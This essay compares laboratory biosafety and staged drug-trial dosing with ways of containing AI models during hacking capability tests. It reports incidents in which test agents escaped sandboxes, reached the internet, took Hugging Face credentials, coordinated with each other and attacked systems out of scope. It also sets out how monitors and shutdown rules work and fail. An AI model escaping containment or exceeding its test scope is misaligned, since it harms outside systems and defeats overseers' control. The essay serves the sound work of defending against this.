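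The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold select agents, has better data because the law requires reports and the program knows whom it has approved. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, a term that covers worker exposures as well as escapes past the primary barriers. None caused illness. Registered laboratories submitted 83 of the reports and had 8,902 people with approved access, or about nine releases a year per thousand people. This is one of the few rates that anyone can calculate, but the headcount includes everyone with approval, even those who rarely handle a pathogen.

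The other 190 reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as clinical laboratories that found a select agent in a sample. These laboratories, which had not prepared for such pathogens, accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received monitoring or treatment after a release. One cause the program lists is that staff handle samples on an open bench, without proper protective equipment, before identifying the select agent in them.

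Reports of releases have also increased. The program's report for 2018, as quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch, lists 193, including 66 from registered laboratories. The increase could mean more accidents or more honest reporting, and outsiders would face the same uncertainty if an AI developer disclosed more incidents than its rivals.

### The shared drains at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which devastates livestock but rarely affects people, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, and Merial, a commercial vaccine maker, both worked with the virus at the Pirbright site. Blacksell and colleagues class the virus's escape from the site as an engineering failure, in which contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains.

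Merial treated its wastewater before discharging it, but live virus could survive this first treatment. The water then ran through the institute's drains to a final treatment plant, so the drains were part of the containment even though they lay outside both organisations' laboratories. The institute, Merial and the government's environment department had discussed replacing the drains for years, but nobody had provided the money. Each organisation could follow its own laboratory procedures and still depend on drains that nobody had taken full responsibility for.

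Responsibility for the open internet connection in Irregular's test environments was similarly unclear. OpenAI's package service resembles the drain more closely because it was a shared utility that ran through the barrier. But OpenAI owned everything on its side, so split responsibility between companies cannot explain that failure. In both cases it would have helped, before testing, to list every connection through the barrier and name one person responsible for each.

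### The anthrax samples at CDC

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory that specialised in bioterrorism response prepared samples of anthrax bacteria for colleagues who worked at a lower level of containment. The staff treated the bacteria with acid to kill them and put some of the material on culture plates to see whether anything grew. They saw no growth after only 24 hours and sent the samples on, although nobody had shown that the treatment reliably killed anthrax spores. About a week later a colleague noticed that bacteria had grown on the plates.

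CDC had to offer preventive treatment to dozens of employees, though none became ill. Its investigation also concluded that the scientists could have used a harmless strain. That would have been biological containment in the Asilomar sense, and the failed inactivation would not have mattered.

Blacksell and colleagues record similar mistakes elsewhere. A British government laboratory sent out live anthrax in 2012, and US military laboratories shipped live cultures in 2015 after failing to inactivate them fully. The publicity around CDC's case in 2014 had evidently not been enough to fix the problem elsewhere. CDC's manual now has an appendix on inactivation and how to verify it. Dhawan and colleagues' 2026 analysis of incidents also found that inadequate inactivation contributed to both deaths and outbreaks.

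Anthropic made the same kind of assumption when it told models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run would have served as a culture plate and very probably exposed the open connection. OpenAI's case is closer to the plate that staff read too early. The company resumed cyber tests after closing the gaps it had found, and agents soon got out through flaws nobody had known about. A simple connection check might well have missed those flaws, because a check finds only the kind of failure it is designed to find.

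### What became of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and described them as loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Models at higher levels needed stronger protection against theft and stronger safeguards on release. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 to define later.

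By 2026, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) seem to have lost much of their original role. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic applied "ASL-3-equivalent" protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known types of biological weapon. Anthropic also assessed whether the model had crossed CB-2, a threshold concerning help for experts and novel weapons, and concluded that it had not. On this evidence, "ASL-3" is now mainly shorthand for a set of protections, and Anthropic classifies models by thresholds for particular abilities.

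The original scheme already differed from laboratory practice. A biologist chooses a biosafety level before starting work, but Anthropic assigned a model's level largely from test results. The levels dealt mainly with theft and release, so they gave little guidance on how to contain a model during the tests.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for data that could teach AI models about dangerous viruses. They state that the scheme shares only its naming with biosafety levels, but it also usefully resembles them in assigning levels in advance, based on what the data would probably enable a model to do. These predictions may be wrong, and the paper presents its tiers as hypotheses that still need testing.

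### Unknown samples and untested models

Laboratories usually know how dangerous a pathogen is before they start work, partly because of the infections that Pike and others recorded. Testers, by contrast, run a capability test to find out how dangerous a model is. This is a serious objection to copying biosafety levels, because testers cannot choose a level in time for the test if it depends on the result.

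Biologists can reply that they also face unknown organisms and handle the suspicious ones as if they were dangerous. Level 4 includes relatives of level 4 pathogens whose risk of transmission is unknown. Under the guidance in Florida State University's *BSL-4*, staff handle an organism that closely resembles a level 4 pathogen at level 4 until they have enough data to move it down.

This reply is only half right, because laboratories need some reason for suspicion before they take extra precautions. A hospital laboratory cannot treat every blood sample as if it contained Ebola, so it handles most under ordinary precautions and is occasionally wrong. CDC's 2009 manual describes a clinical laboratory where a staff member accidentally cultured *Brucella* on an open bench and 8 of the 26 people there became infected. The many exposures in unregistered laboratories suggest the same weakness.

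Developers can be cautious more easily than hospitals, because they test fewer models than hospitals receive samples and know that any new model may be the most capable yet. Under a precautionary default, a new model would start with at least the containment that the most capable existing model needs. For a hacking test, that would mean no route to the internet, local copies of any software the agent needs, no services shared with other systems, live monitoring, and a named person with authority to stop the run. Anthropic already asks outside testers for a sealed environment by default. Under the precautionary default, AISI would have had to justify internet access afresh for Mythos 5.

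Deciding when to relax containment would be harder for AI models than in biology. A laboratory can sequence an unknown sample and, if the organism is familiar, apply everything biologists have learned about it. Testers have no equivalent for a new model. Its predecessor's record offers only a hint, and more training or better scaffolding can make even that out of date. A low score would not be a good reason to relax containment either because, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, the testers may not have tried hard enough. A record of staying in scope would be more relevant, but incidents are so rare, by Irregular's estimate, that a few hundred runs without one would prove very little.

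It would therefore make sense to relax the conditions for one type of test at a time. A model that had behaved well in short capture-the-flag tasks would not automatically qualify for a long exercise with internet access, just as permission to examine a small sample of a bacterium does not extend to growing litres of it. After a substantial change to the model, its tools or its computing budget, testing would return to the strictest conditions.

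Strict containment would also reduce accuracy more in capability testing than it usually does in biology. A virologist can do most experiments on a virus inside a level 4 laboratory. But an AI agent in a sealed network cannot download a new tool or look up a recently discovered flaw, so the test may underestimate what the agent could do for an attacker. Local copies of software and documentation would reduce this problem but could not reproduce the whole internet.

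Level 4 laboratories are also too expensive for most institutions, and small evaluators might be unable to afford the computing equivalent. To reduce the cost, evaluators could share a test environment. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sensitive biological data, in which researchers bring their own code to a secure environment and can take out only checked results.

The reply from biology also holds only if the strictest level is strict enough. For laboratories, there is some evidence that it is. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, work in the laboratories it regulates has caused no worker deaths and no known illness in the general public. Test sandboxes have no comparable record, and OpenAI's supposedly closed one failed against models that, unlike a virus, could look for a way out. Before running the most dangerous tests on a new model,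 developers would first need to test the sandbox itself, for example by having human experts and older models try to break out of it.

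## Containment rules for capability tests since August 2026

Developers and governments have begun to ask testers for such checks. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI, three US agencies and Australia's signals intelligence agency all published measures for containing models during tests. The documents, none of which is law, overlap a good deal but differ on how much internet access a test may have.

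### Pausing and resuming

After finding its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal cyber tests. Both had resumed by 31 August. It had also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and earning rewards for success. Most of that training had also resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

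AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber tests. In August it promised that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests in real time, and reassess how it designs tests and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI had published its conditions first, somebody would probably have noticed if it had restarted on weaker terms.

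OpenAI paused research and training as well as tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided workload by workload which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

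### Who has to follow the rules

Anthropic's conditions come closest to binding outsiders, because Anthropic can refuse to supply a model to anyone who won't commit to them. They cover every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. OpenAI's and AISI's measures are rules for their own staff. OpenAI calls its measures requirements, but OpenAI itself decides whether a workload meets them.

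The other two documents are government advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices from the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI.) Hale notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) that the practices are meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests. It covers tests in which a model can run code or use networks and credentials, or in which testers have switched off its safeguards.

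The UK has no plans to use AISI as a regulator here. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", though it hopes that shared practice will later feed into formal standards. CDC's biosafety manual is also only advice, but a US laboratory that holds select agents has a certificate it can lose, while a developer that ignores the US or Australian guidance has no certificate at risk.

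The table matches each measure with its clearest source and with the nearest thing that laboratories do.

| Measure | Clearest source | Nearest laboratory practice |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Anthropic | Sealed cabinets for the most dangerous organisms |
| Several independent barriers | OpenAI | Cabinet, double doors and inward airflow used together |
| Checking the seal before each test | Anthropic | Certifying a safety cabinet before use |
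| Checking that the task can be solved | Anthropic | Positive control, a sample known to give a result |
| Written scope | Anthropic; NIST, NSA and CISA | Certificate that names the permitted agents and activities |
| Live monitoring with power to halt | OpenAI; Anthropic | Airflow alarms |
| Short-lived credentials | ASD | Approvals that expire |
| Rehearsed shutdown | ASD; NIST, NSA and CISA | Regular emergency drills |

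### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic's default allows only one connection out of the sandbox, to the API through which the test software sends requests to the model on Anthropic's servers. Evaluators should keep the API keys outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot take them. The US agencies are less strict. They advise testers to limit network access, where possible to a short list of approved addresses, and to send any remaining traffic through a monitored gateway.

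Several security experts wanted to go further. They said in July that the models best at hacking may need a fully isolated environment, because OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Outside evaluators usually cannot isolate a test completely, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the test has to connect to it. The channel left open for this has a single narrow purpose, as OpenAI's package service did, and it deserves more checking than anything else in the set-up.

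### Adding barriers that fail separately

OpenAI now designs its controls so that an agent that takes over one workload or supporting service does not gain access to the internet or another internal network as a result. It has also been removing shared services that might be vulnerable, in direct response to what happened with the package service. The US agencies advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes and flaws. They also recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. Either measure would have made it harder to keep OpenAI's message board going.

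The number of barriers can be a misleading measure of containment. Putting one sandbox inside another adds little if both run the same software, because a single flaw could open both. The nearest equivalent to Asilomar's mix of physical and biological containment is a combination of different kinds of barriers, such as an isolated machine, a network that blocks outgoing traffic by default, and a monitor that ends the run.

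### Checking the seal before each test

Anthropic asks evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. This takes little effort and is meant to catch mistakes like the open connection in Irregular's environments.

Before the runs begin, the model should also look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first studies the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. Anthropic wants evaluators to do this at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs and a few attempts might not reveal a rare escape.

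Laboratories have done something similar for decades. Under CDC's manual, they have a safety cabinet certified when it is installed, after anyone moves or repairs it, and at least once a year. At biosafety level 4, staff also inspect the essential containment systems every day before work starts. A technician who certifies a cabinet measures airflow with instruments, whereas Anthropic's check uses the model itself. This tests the sandbox against the same abilities it will have to contain, but the result depends partly on the model trying hard and reporting honestly. The US agencies advise having people as well as AI systems attack the controls, which helps with this problem. They would allow AI systems to do so only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

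### Solvable tasks and written scope

Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, since unsolvable tasks make out-of-scope actions more likely. Defective tasks seem to be common. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards a model could earn by cheating, even though it had already been screening for such defects. These environments were used for training rather than capability tests.

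The check is hard to apply to the most difficult tasks. A tester can prove that a task is solvable by solving it, but no model has solved some of the ExploitGym tasks. Dropping every unproven task would make the test safer but less informative, because the hardest tasks are the ones that distinguish the best models. Testers could keep some of these tasks if the agent had a way to give up without penalty, as in Anthropic's re-run experiment.

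Every prompt should also state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, the model has to work out for itself what is real. The US agencies also want agents to have clear instructions on scope. ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, instructions of this kind made out-of-scope attacks much rarer but did not guarantee that they would stop.

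### Monitoring that can end a run

Anthropic now uses a classifier in its internal tests to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must run a monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and the monitor must be given the scope of the exercise.

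OpenAI's system uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

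Under the new rule, staff must stop a run if they are uncertain whether it should continue. On 27 June the on-call staff were uncertain but saw no need to stop, so the run went on. If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should follow detection within about an hour. On 19 July, the first halts came five and a half hours after the alert. Agents can still do a lot in an hour, and Anthropic's approach avoids that wait by blocking the action itself when the classifier recognises the problem.

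Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it needs roughly 20% as much as the model activity it covers. A small evaluator may struggle to supply that much, and a large one has a constant incentive to monitor less.

Human review remains a weak point. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. People also cannot read most of the material. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test because there is so much data. Johnson also reports that the US agencies caution against relying on AI alone.

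A monitor in a hacking test has to determine whether the agent's actions were permitted, so a written scope matters as much to the monitor as to the agent. A laboratory airflow alarm is simpler because it only has to detect air flowing the wrong way.

### Credentials that expire and shutdowns that people have practised

ASD recommends giving agents few permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. If an agent copies such a credential to an outside site or leaves it for another agent, it soon stops working. The measure protects only the tester's own credentials. Hugging Face set the lifetime of the credentials that OpenAI's agents took from it, so the measure would not have shortened it. But a short-lived credential for access to the model would end an unattended run automatically when it expired, much as an escaped bacterium dies without a nutrient it needs.

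ASD advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and ensure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. The US agencies recommend drills that cover everything from detection to reporting, with incident criteria and severity scores set beforehand. US laboratories with select agents must already hold a drill or exercise at least once a year. A useful drill for AI testers would begin with an ambiguous alert like the one OpenAI received in June. Practising only the shutdown would miss the point at which OpenAI's response failed, since nobody had tried to shut the run down.

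According to Johnson, the US guidance also asks executives to take a larger part in decisions to pause or restart work, once they know the risks. This seems right for restarting, but it would be a mistake for pausing if a night-shift engineer had to wait for an executive. A sensible policy would let many people stop a test and very few restart it.

### Evidence that the measures work

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. This favours routine verification, because people had made the errors when setting up the sandboxes. However, Anthropic ran this search itself, and an earlier search of its records had missed an incident.

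*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its new containment barriers, using large amounts of computing power. The models found weaknesses in hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), in the blocks on internet access and in the separation between tasks. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences.

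OpenAI deserves credit for looking for flaws and publishing what it found, but the result is still uncomfortable because these barriers had already been improved. The search may also have missed some flaws, as OpenAI's repairs in early July did. The amount of computing power needed to find the next flaw would be more informative than a list of past ones. If a search with ten times the computing power found nothing new, that would be some reassurance, but only for the models that did the searching. Testers would have to repeat the search for each more capable model.

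*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets containment in sandboxed environments as the safeguard for models still in research. Alignment tests and close monitoring begin when staff start using a model internally.

A few months without a known incident would not prove much either. Irregular put the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, a developer that had changed nothing would have about a 37% chance of having no incidents in 10,000 runs. It might also fail to notice incidents that did happen. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers locked their systems down quickly after the summer but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

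### What a sealed test cannot measure

AISI tests models under what it calls "deliberately permissive conditions", and it gave its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. If a sealed test understates what a model could do for such an attacker, a developer might release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as their test tasks, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Attacks inside a sealed network and attacks over the open internet are different sets of tasks.

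Indirect evidence suggests that testing without internet access could greatly understate a model's capability, since better scaffolding greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on tasks involving software flaws. But scaffolding differs from internet access, and a model that already knows the standard hacking tools may lose little if testers supply local copies. Cyber ranges without active defenders overstate capability, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

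Testers could measure the gap directly by giving an older model with a good record the same solvable tasks twice, once sealed and once with internet access through a monitored gateway. The difference in scores would give a rough estimate of how much sealing lowers performance, at least for that model. AISI could also list what its agents downloaded in the 112 runs in which they stayed in scope. If most of it was ordinary software, a local library would restore much of the realism.

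OpenAI has chosen a compromise of this sort for training. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web. A model can read a stored page, but it cannot use the copy to break into the real site or publish malicious code there. However, the copy goes out of date and will lack some pages. An agent that needs a missing page faces the same problem as an agent with an unsolvable task, so testers would have to check that each task can be solved with the copy alone.

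Simulated services let a model act as well as read. Anthropic used them to study the behaviour of a model it had trained on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. It placed the model in scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, and another language model made up the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, but no real system was at risk. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same scenarios. This method is better for finding out what a model is inclined to do than what it can do, because a language model simulating a server may let an attack succeed that a real server would stop, or stop one that a real server would let through.

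Some tests will still need the real internet, and Anthropic decides these case by case. It works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This condition is sensible, but it doesn't address whether the test is worth the risk. An evaluator should also have to explain what a sealed test would miss and which decision the answer could change. Laboratories have to persuade the health secretary to approve restricted experiments, and the secretary has no stake in the outcome, whereas Anthropic wants the results of the tests it approves.

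## What investigations of failed drug trials show about staged exposure

Drug trials have to give a new medicine to people to learn what it does to the human body, just as some capability tests will need the real internet. Trials can't rely on containment the way a laboratory handling a virus can, so they limit harm mainly by staging exposure, which means starting with very little, watching what happens, and increasing it in steps. Official investigators have examined two trials in which this went badly wrong, one in London in 2006 and one in Rennes, in western France, in 2016.

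### How US law lets people take an unapproved drug

Starting a trial takes more than filing an investigational new drug application (IND) and waiting thirty days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the company and the doctors running the trial must also follow federal rules on informed consent and ethics review. A committee, usually called an institutional review board, does the ethics review and is responsible for the participants' rights, safety and well-being.

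Trials of a new drug generally have three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 trials are small. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred of them, and phase 3 usually involves between several hundred and several thousand. According to eCFR, the FDA concentrates on safety when it reviews phase 1 trials, and from phase 2 onwards it also considers whether the study is good enough to produce useful data.

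If the FDA objects, it can impose a clinical hold, an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one that has started. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that a hold can cover all or only some of the studies under an IND. The agency also sends companies comments and advice, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), these are binding only if they come with a hold order.

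In September 2026 the FDA announced a pilot programme to speed up first-in-human trials while, it says, keeping its standards for participants' safety (FDA, 2026). *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the programme will pair drugmakers with research institutions.

### Raising the dose in steps

In a typical phase 1 trial, researchers divide the volunteers into small groups. The first group takes a single low dose, and if they tolerate it, the next group takes a higher one. Another part of the trial repeats this process with daily doses, because a drug that is harmless as a single dose may build up in the body.

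Sentinel dosing staggers exposure within a group as well. One person takes the drug, often alongside one who takes a placebo, and the staff watch them before dosing anyone else.

Neither precaution protects the first person to take a dangerous dose. Staging limits how many people get hurt, but the first volunteer's safety depends on a safe starting dose.

### London, March 2006

On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody designed to act on the immune system, and two received a placebo. The staff dosed the six within minutes of one another, so all had received the drug before anyone could see how the first man reacted. All six suffered multiorgan failure (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The two on placebo were unharmed (The Scientist, *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*).

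The UK medicines regulator suspended the trial and looked for a mistake. *UK clinical trial disaster* quotes its interim findings, which ruled out errors in how the drug had been made, diluted or given. The most likely cause was an unpredicted biological action in humans. An expert group led by the molecular biologist Gordon Duff then concluded that the antibody had hit its intended target and set off a cytokine storm, a runaway release of immune signalling molecules.

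The starting dose had come from animal tests. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that Duff's group saw an "inherent hazard" in choosing doses this way for drugs that act specifically on one species. An animal barely responds to such a drug, so it can tolerate a dose that would be dangerous for a person.

The group made 22 recommendations. In trials of this kind, it wanted one person to receive the first dose, with enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else was treated, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also wanted companies and regulators to share more information about adverse reactions. Because the six men's reactions began within hours, dosing one person first (sentinel dosing) would very probably have spared all but the first man.

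To protect the first volunteer, regulators changed how companies choose the starting dose. The older method takes the highest dose at which animals show no observable harm, converts it to a human equivalent and applies a safety margin. The alternative starts from the smallest dose that researchers expect to have any biological effect in a person. The European Medicines Agency included this method in its 2007 guideline on first-in-human trials, for drugs that meet its higher-risk criteria.

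In AI testing, the closest equivalent of the laboratory animal is the previous model. AISI gave Mythos 5 open internet access, as it had done with earlier models. This follows the older method but leaves out the safety margin, since the tester starts at the highest exposure that caused no known harm in a less sensitive subject. The newer method would start with the least access that would let the model do anything of interest. For a hacking test, that means a sealed network and a few basic tools.

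### Rennes, January 2016

The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme called FAAH, mainly to treat nerve pain. It hired a contractor, Biotrial, to run the first human trial. Two official French reports describe what happened. France's medicines agency, ANSM, asked outside experts to look for the cause, and the result was the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (ANSM, 2016). *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016) reports an inspection of how the organisations had behaved. ANSM had authorised the trial, so the second report is the better guide to whether it should have done so.

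The trial began in July 2015 with single doses, which rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg across eight groups of eight people. In each group, six people received the drug and two received a placebo, and a sentinel pair took their doses before the rest. The trial then moved to daily doses for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg, with 100 mg planned next. In this part, everyone in a group started together.

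The 50 mg group began on 6 January 2016. One man went to hospital in a serious condition on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose. The staff gave the other five their sixth dose at eight the next morning. D'Autume and Duhamel found that nobody had asked the hospital how he was, although he had been there for more than ten hours and had got worse in the early morning. Biotrial stopped dosing later that day. By 15 January the other five were in hospital too. The first man died. Of the other five, two still had neurological symptoms at discharge and one had no specific symptoms.

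D'Autume and Duhamel call it a major failing not to have found out about the man and suspended dosing. They found two others: Biotrial did not tell the other volunteers about him or ask whether they wished to continue, though French law required both, and neither company informed the medicines agency until 14 January.

The protocol set a limit of half the group for severe reactions, meaning those that prevent a person from carrying on with daily life. It set no limit for serious reactions, meaning those that threaten life or put someone in hospital, and had no rule for stopping partway through a group's course. It therefore did not require the staff to act when one man was in a coma. Yet the inspectors concluded that the protocol broke no regulation and that the agency had been entitled to approve it.

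### How the dose got too high

The starting dose in Rennes was cautious, at about one four-hundredth of the dose that the animal tests supported. The problem was the highest doses. ANSM's experts calculated from the animal data that blocking the enzyme completely in a person should take between 10 and 40 mg, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough. By the time the trial reached 50 mg, each dose was about ten times the amount needed to block the enzyme, and the excess could bind to something else in the brain.

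The experts thought Bial should have revised its plan in light of those measurements, which came from the trial's own volunteers. Instead, the daily dose, which had doubled at each step up to 20 mg, was then multiplied by two and a half, to 50 mg. When Bial and Biotrial approved that increase, their latest data on how the body cleared the drug came from the 10 mg group, two dose levels below. The results from the 20 mg group, which would have shown the drug starting to accumulate faster than the dose was rising, were not ready.

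They had also worked from averages, which hide a single volunteer who clears a drug unusually slowly. Two people in the 10 mg group had blurred vision on two occasions, for up to half an hour each time, which may have been a warning. The monitoring committee judged this irrelevant, perhaps correctly, because nobody at 20 mg reported it.

The 2007 guideline offered little help because it dealt with the danger the London trial had exposed, a bad starting dose for an unusually risky drug, and BIA 10-2474 did not count as unusually risky. The experts found only a sentence on increasing the dose, which advised caution. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised the guideline to cover the later steps of early trials as well as the first dose. It now covers how sponsors set the maximum dose, when they must stop, and how they review incoming data before each increase. Rules written after an accident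 tend to fit that accident, so AI testers who have just closed their internet connections can expect the next failure to come from somewhere else.

### What a case investigation can prove

The French investigators were good at establishing who did what and when, and at ruling out possible causes. One suggestion was that the six volunteers given 50 mg shared a genetic trait that made them vulnerable. About 38% of people carry one variant of the enzyme system, and the experts calculated that the chance of all six having it was roughly 3 in 1,000. They could also dismiss contaminated food, because it would have had to affect only the people on the active drug.

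The experts left open two mechanisms by which the drug might have damaged the brain, and could not explain why four animal species had shown nothing comparable at far higher doses. They also acknowledged that animals given enormous doses always show some damage, so anyone who searches the records after an accident will probably find an apparent warning. A few rodents did have lesions in the relevant part of the brain, but the experts concluded that nobody could reasonably have treated these as a signal.

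The two reports even disagree about what Biotrial believed on the night of 10 January. ANSM's experts thought that the company had not suspected the drug, and inferred this from the fact that it gave the next dose. The inspectors report that Biotrial had already acknowledged a possible link when the man went to hospital. I would be inclined to trust

 the inspectors here, because their job was to establish who was responsible for what, whereas the experts were looking for the cause of the illness.

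Two disasters also can't show how well staging works, because investigators study trials that failed, and nobody writes a report when a sentinel volunteer feels ill and the others are sent home undosed. In Rennes, 84 other people took the drug without serious harm. It's also uncertain how much sentinel dosing would have helped there, since the symptoms took five days to appear. If one man had started a day before the others, they would have had four doses by the time he fell ill, and his illness would have protected them only if the staff had then stopped dosing.

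### Staging a capability test

Developers could apply the same approach to a capability test, although a test has several equivalents of a dose: the number of runs, the length of each run, the agent's tools and what the agent can reach. A staged test would begin with a handful of runs in a sealed environment, with a person or a live monitor following each one to the end. The tester would then increase one factor at a time, because if the agent got more tools and a network connection together, nobody could tell which of them caused a problem.

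A few watched runs would catch common problems and miss rare ones. Out-of-scope actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, so ten runs picked at random would have had a nearly 60% chance of including at least one. At the rate Irregular estimates for its own incidents, fewer than 1 in 10,000, ten runs would have at most a 0.1% chance of showing one. Sentinel runs therefore cannot replace monitoring the thousands of runs that follow, but they are still useful for finding faults that affect every run, such as an internet connection left open.

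The early runs also have to be as long as the later ones. In Rennes, people who took a single 100 mg dose were fine, but 50 mg a day caused harm on the fifth day. Irregular's incidents usually came after hundreds of turns, so an hour of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a day-long run will go.

Staged testing needs separate steps for increasing the number of parallel runs. In a drug trial, one volunteer's reaction does not make the next volunteer's worse, but OpenAI's agents shared what they found, and watching a single run could not have revealed what they would do together. A tester might go from one agent to ten, then a hundred, and check for contact between them after each increase.

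There should be a fixed review between steps, and testing should continue only if the reviewers approve it. The mistakes in Rennes suggest that reviewers need complete results from the step just finished and should look at the worst run as well as the average. A single agent was responsible for most of AISI's 19 out-of-scope actions, and an average over 122 runs would have made the problem look minor. The steps should get smaller as exposure increases.

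Reviewers should also ask whether the next step is needed at all. Once a dose fully blocks an enzyme, doctors learn little from a higher one about whether the drug works. AI capability has no known ceiling of this kind, since performance keeps rising with computing power. But if a model has already done enough to require the developer's strongest safeguards, a more dangerous test may not change the decision that depends on it.

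All this takes time, though much less than in medicine. The Rennes trial took six months to get from its first dose to 50 mg a day. Anthropic's affected runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work each, so a test with four or five stages might take a week or two longer. That delay matters to a developer in a hurry to release a model, but it is clearly worth accepting when tests restart after a failure. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and its timeline shows that the agents first connected to the internet at six minutes past midnight on 8 July, so a day of closely watched runs might have caught it.

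### Rennes and the decision of 27 June

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. Both there and in the Rennes trial, people carried on after a warning, without information that others already had. The hospital knew that the man in Rennes was deteriorating. Another team at OpenAI already knew that agents had reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither organisation had a clear rule that made stopping the default.

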